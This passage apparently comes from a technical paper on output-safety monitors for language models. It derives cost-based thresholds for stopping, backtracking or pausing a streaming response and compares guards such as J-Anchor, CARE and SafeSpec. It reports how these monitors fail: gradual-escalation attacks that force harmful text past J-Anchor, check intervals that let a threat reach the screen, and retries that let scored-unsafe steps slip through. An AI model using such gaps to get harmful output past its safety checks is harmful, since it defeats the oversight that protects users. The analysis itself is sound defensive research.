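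The initial check protects ordinary use. Without it, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%. But the check can also miss attacks. Yang and colleagues tested 100 conversations in which an attacker escalated gradually and then forced 500 tokens of a harmful answer. J-Anchor switched on in 84 of them, and one of those ended in harm. It stayed off in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in harm.

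### A threshold from costs

Suppose a system has one chance to act, before any harm has appeared. Let M be the cost of a missed harm and N the cost of a needless stop, meaning a stop to a response that would have ended safely. Stopping costs (1 − q)N on average, and continuing costs qM. The system should therefore stop if

q > N / (N + M).

If a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. A threshold of 0.95 would be right only if a needless stop were 19 times as bad as a missed harm. Few developers would accept that weighting, so the point of no return is usually the wrong trigger for a system with only one chance to step in.

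Sel and colleagues' training rewards imply a threshold of this kind. A response with a violation scores −1 if the violation is left uncorrected and +1 if it is successfully corrected, so missing a violation loses 2 points. A safe response scores +1 if left alone and −0.5 if text is needlessly deleted, so a needless deletion loses 1.5 points. The model should therefore delete text if the probability that the text contains a violation is above 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. If every correction failed, scoring −0.2, the threshold would rise to 0.65. Unlike q, which concerns the ending, these probabilities concern text already written.

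### Checking while the text appears

Most systems can check more than once, which makes waiting worthwhile. Let d be the probability that harm reaches the user before the next check, and s′ the prefix at that check if it hasn't. The lowest expected cost from prefix s is

V(s) = min{ (1 − q(s))N, dM + (1 − d)E[V(s′)] }.

The system should stop when the first term is smaller. If d is zero, waiting costs nothing but time.

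In the letter to Sam, q is 0.10 at the prompt. With M = 20 and N = 1, the threshold for stopping is 0.048, so a system that can decide only once, at the prompt, would stop every response, with an average loss of 0.90. A system that can wait two steps, during which nothing harmful appears, would let "I can't" continue and stop the other three openings, which lowers the average loss to 0.22. It would stop 14.5% of responses, about 5 percentage points of them needlessly, and miss harm in about 0.9%.

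With a perfect judge, a system that held back each response until it was finished would have none of these drawbacks, but users would have to wait for every answer.

**The interval between checks.** If a system displays each token as soon as it is generated and checks every 100 tokens, a 20-token threat that starts at a random place will be fully on screen before the next check about 80% of the time. *CARE* hides 40 tokens and checks every 20, so the guard usually checks a harmful passage twice before the user sees its first word.

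**Repeated checks.** With the exact q, false alarms are limited even if the system checks at every token. The martingale argument that limits how often a response turns back also applies here, so a system that stops the first time q reaches c stops at most q₀/c of the responses to a prompt. Needless stops make up at most q₀(1 − c)/c of the responses. For q₀ = 0.001 and c = 0.05, these limits are 2% and 1.9%.

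Repeated checks give an estimate more chances to cross the threshold by mistake. Suppose the true value of q stays at 0.30 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. With a threshold of 0.50, one check raises a false alarm 2.3% of the time, but 20 checks raise at least one 37% of the time. In practice, neighbouring checks have similar errors, so the increase is smaller. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms further but delays the stop.

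**Harm already delivered.** The decision to stop should depend only on the harm still to come. In the formula for one chance, this means replacing qM with the expected additional harm from continuing. After the first threat to Sam, q stays at 1 whatever follows. If the first sentence did 15 units of harm and a second would do 5, stopping prevents 5. If only "Best wishes," is left, stopping prevents nothing. For dangerous instructions, most of the harm may come from a final step, so a late stop can still prevent most of it.

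### Responses that would have recovered

Early stopping also blocks responses that would have ended safely. Among responses stopped at a given q, the share that would have been safe is 1 − q. With a threshold of 0.048, up to 19 in 20 stops could be unnecessary. *SafeSpec* makes three related objections to hard stops: safety scores for a single step are noisy, a fixed refusal discards reasoning that may have been partly correct, and frequent interruptions make the model worse at complex tasks.

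How much a user loses from a needless stop depends on what the response would have become. After "Sure," in the letter to Sam, 45% of responses end safely. The polite version, which the user might have wanted, accounts for 43 of those 45 percentage points. If the safe endings had all been refusals, the user would have lost almost nothing by getting a standard refusal instead. A judge that only labels responses safe or harmful can't distinguish these cases, so measuring N requires a second judge that rates usefulness.

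Backtracking reduces the loss from a false alarm. Suppose a missed harm counts as a loss of 20 units and a lost answer as a loss of 1. If a needless reset causes only a short delay, counted as a loss of 0.05, the threshold for stepping in falls from 0.048 to 0.0025. This assumes that the new attempt is as useful as the old one and that deletion reliably prevents the harm. Under these assumptions, the needless resets in the 2024 study are easier to justify than the same number of refusals would be.

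But a system designed to recover can continue when it should stop. Once *SafeSpec* runs out of retries, it can continue with a step that still scores as unsafe. Sampling more candidates also gives the model more chances to produce one whose harm the scorer misses. Stopping when every candidate fails would prevent the first problem but not the second.

The system can also pause the display while the model keeps generating. After "Sure," q is 0.55, but one phrase later it is either 0.96 or 0.14. With a threshold between those values, the system can then stop the response at 0.96 and show the one at 0.14. The wait is short here because the next phrase settles most of the uncertainty. If q rises slowly over hundreds of tokens, the user may have to wait for most of the answer.
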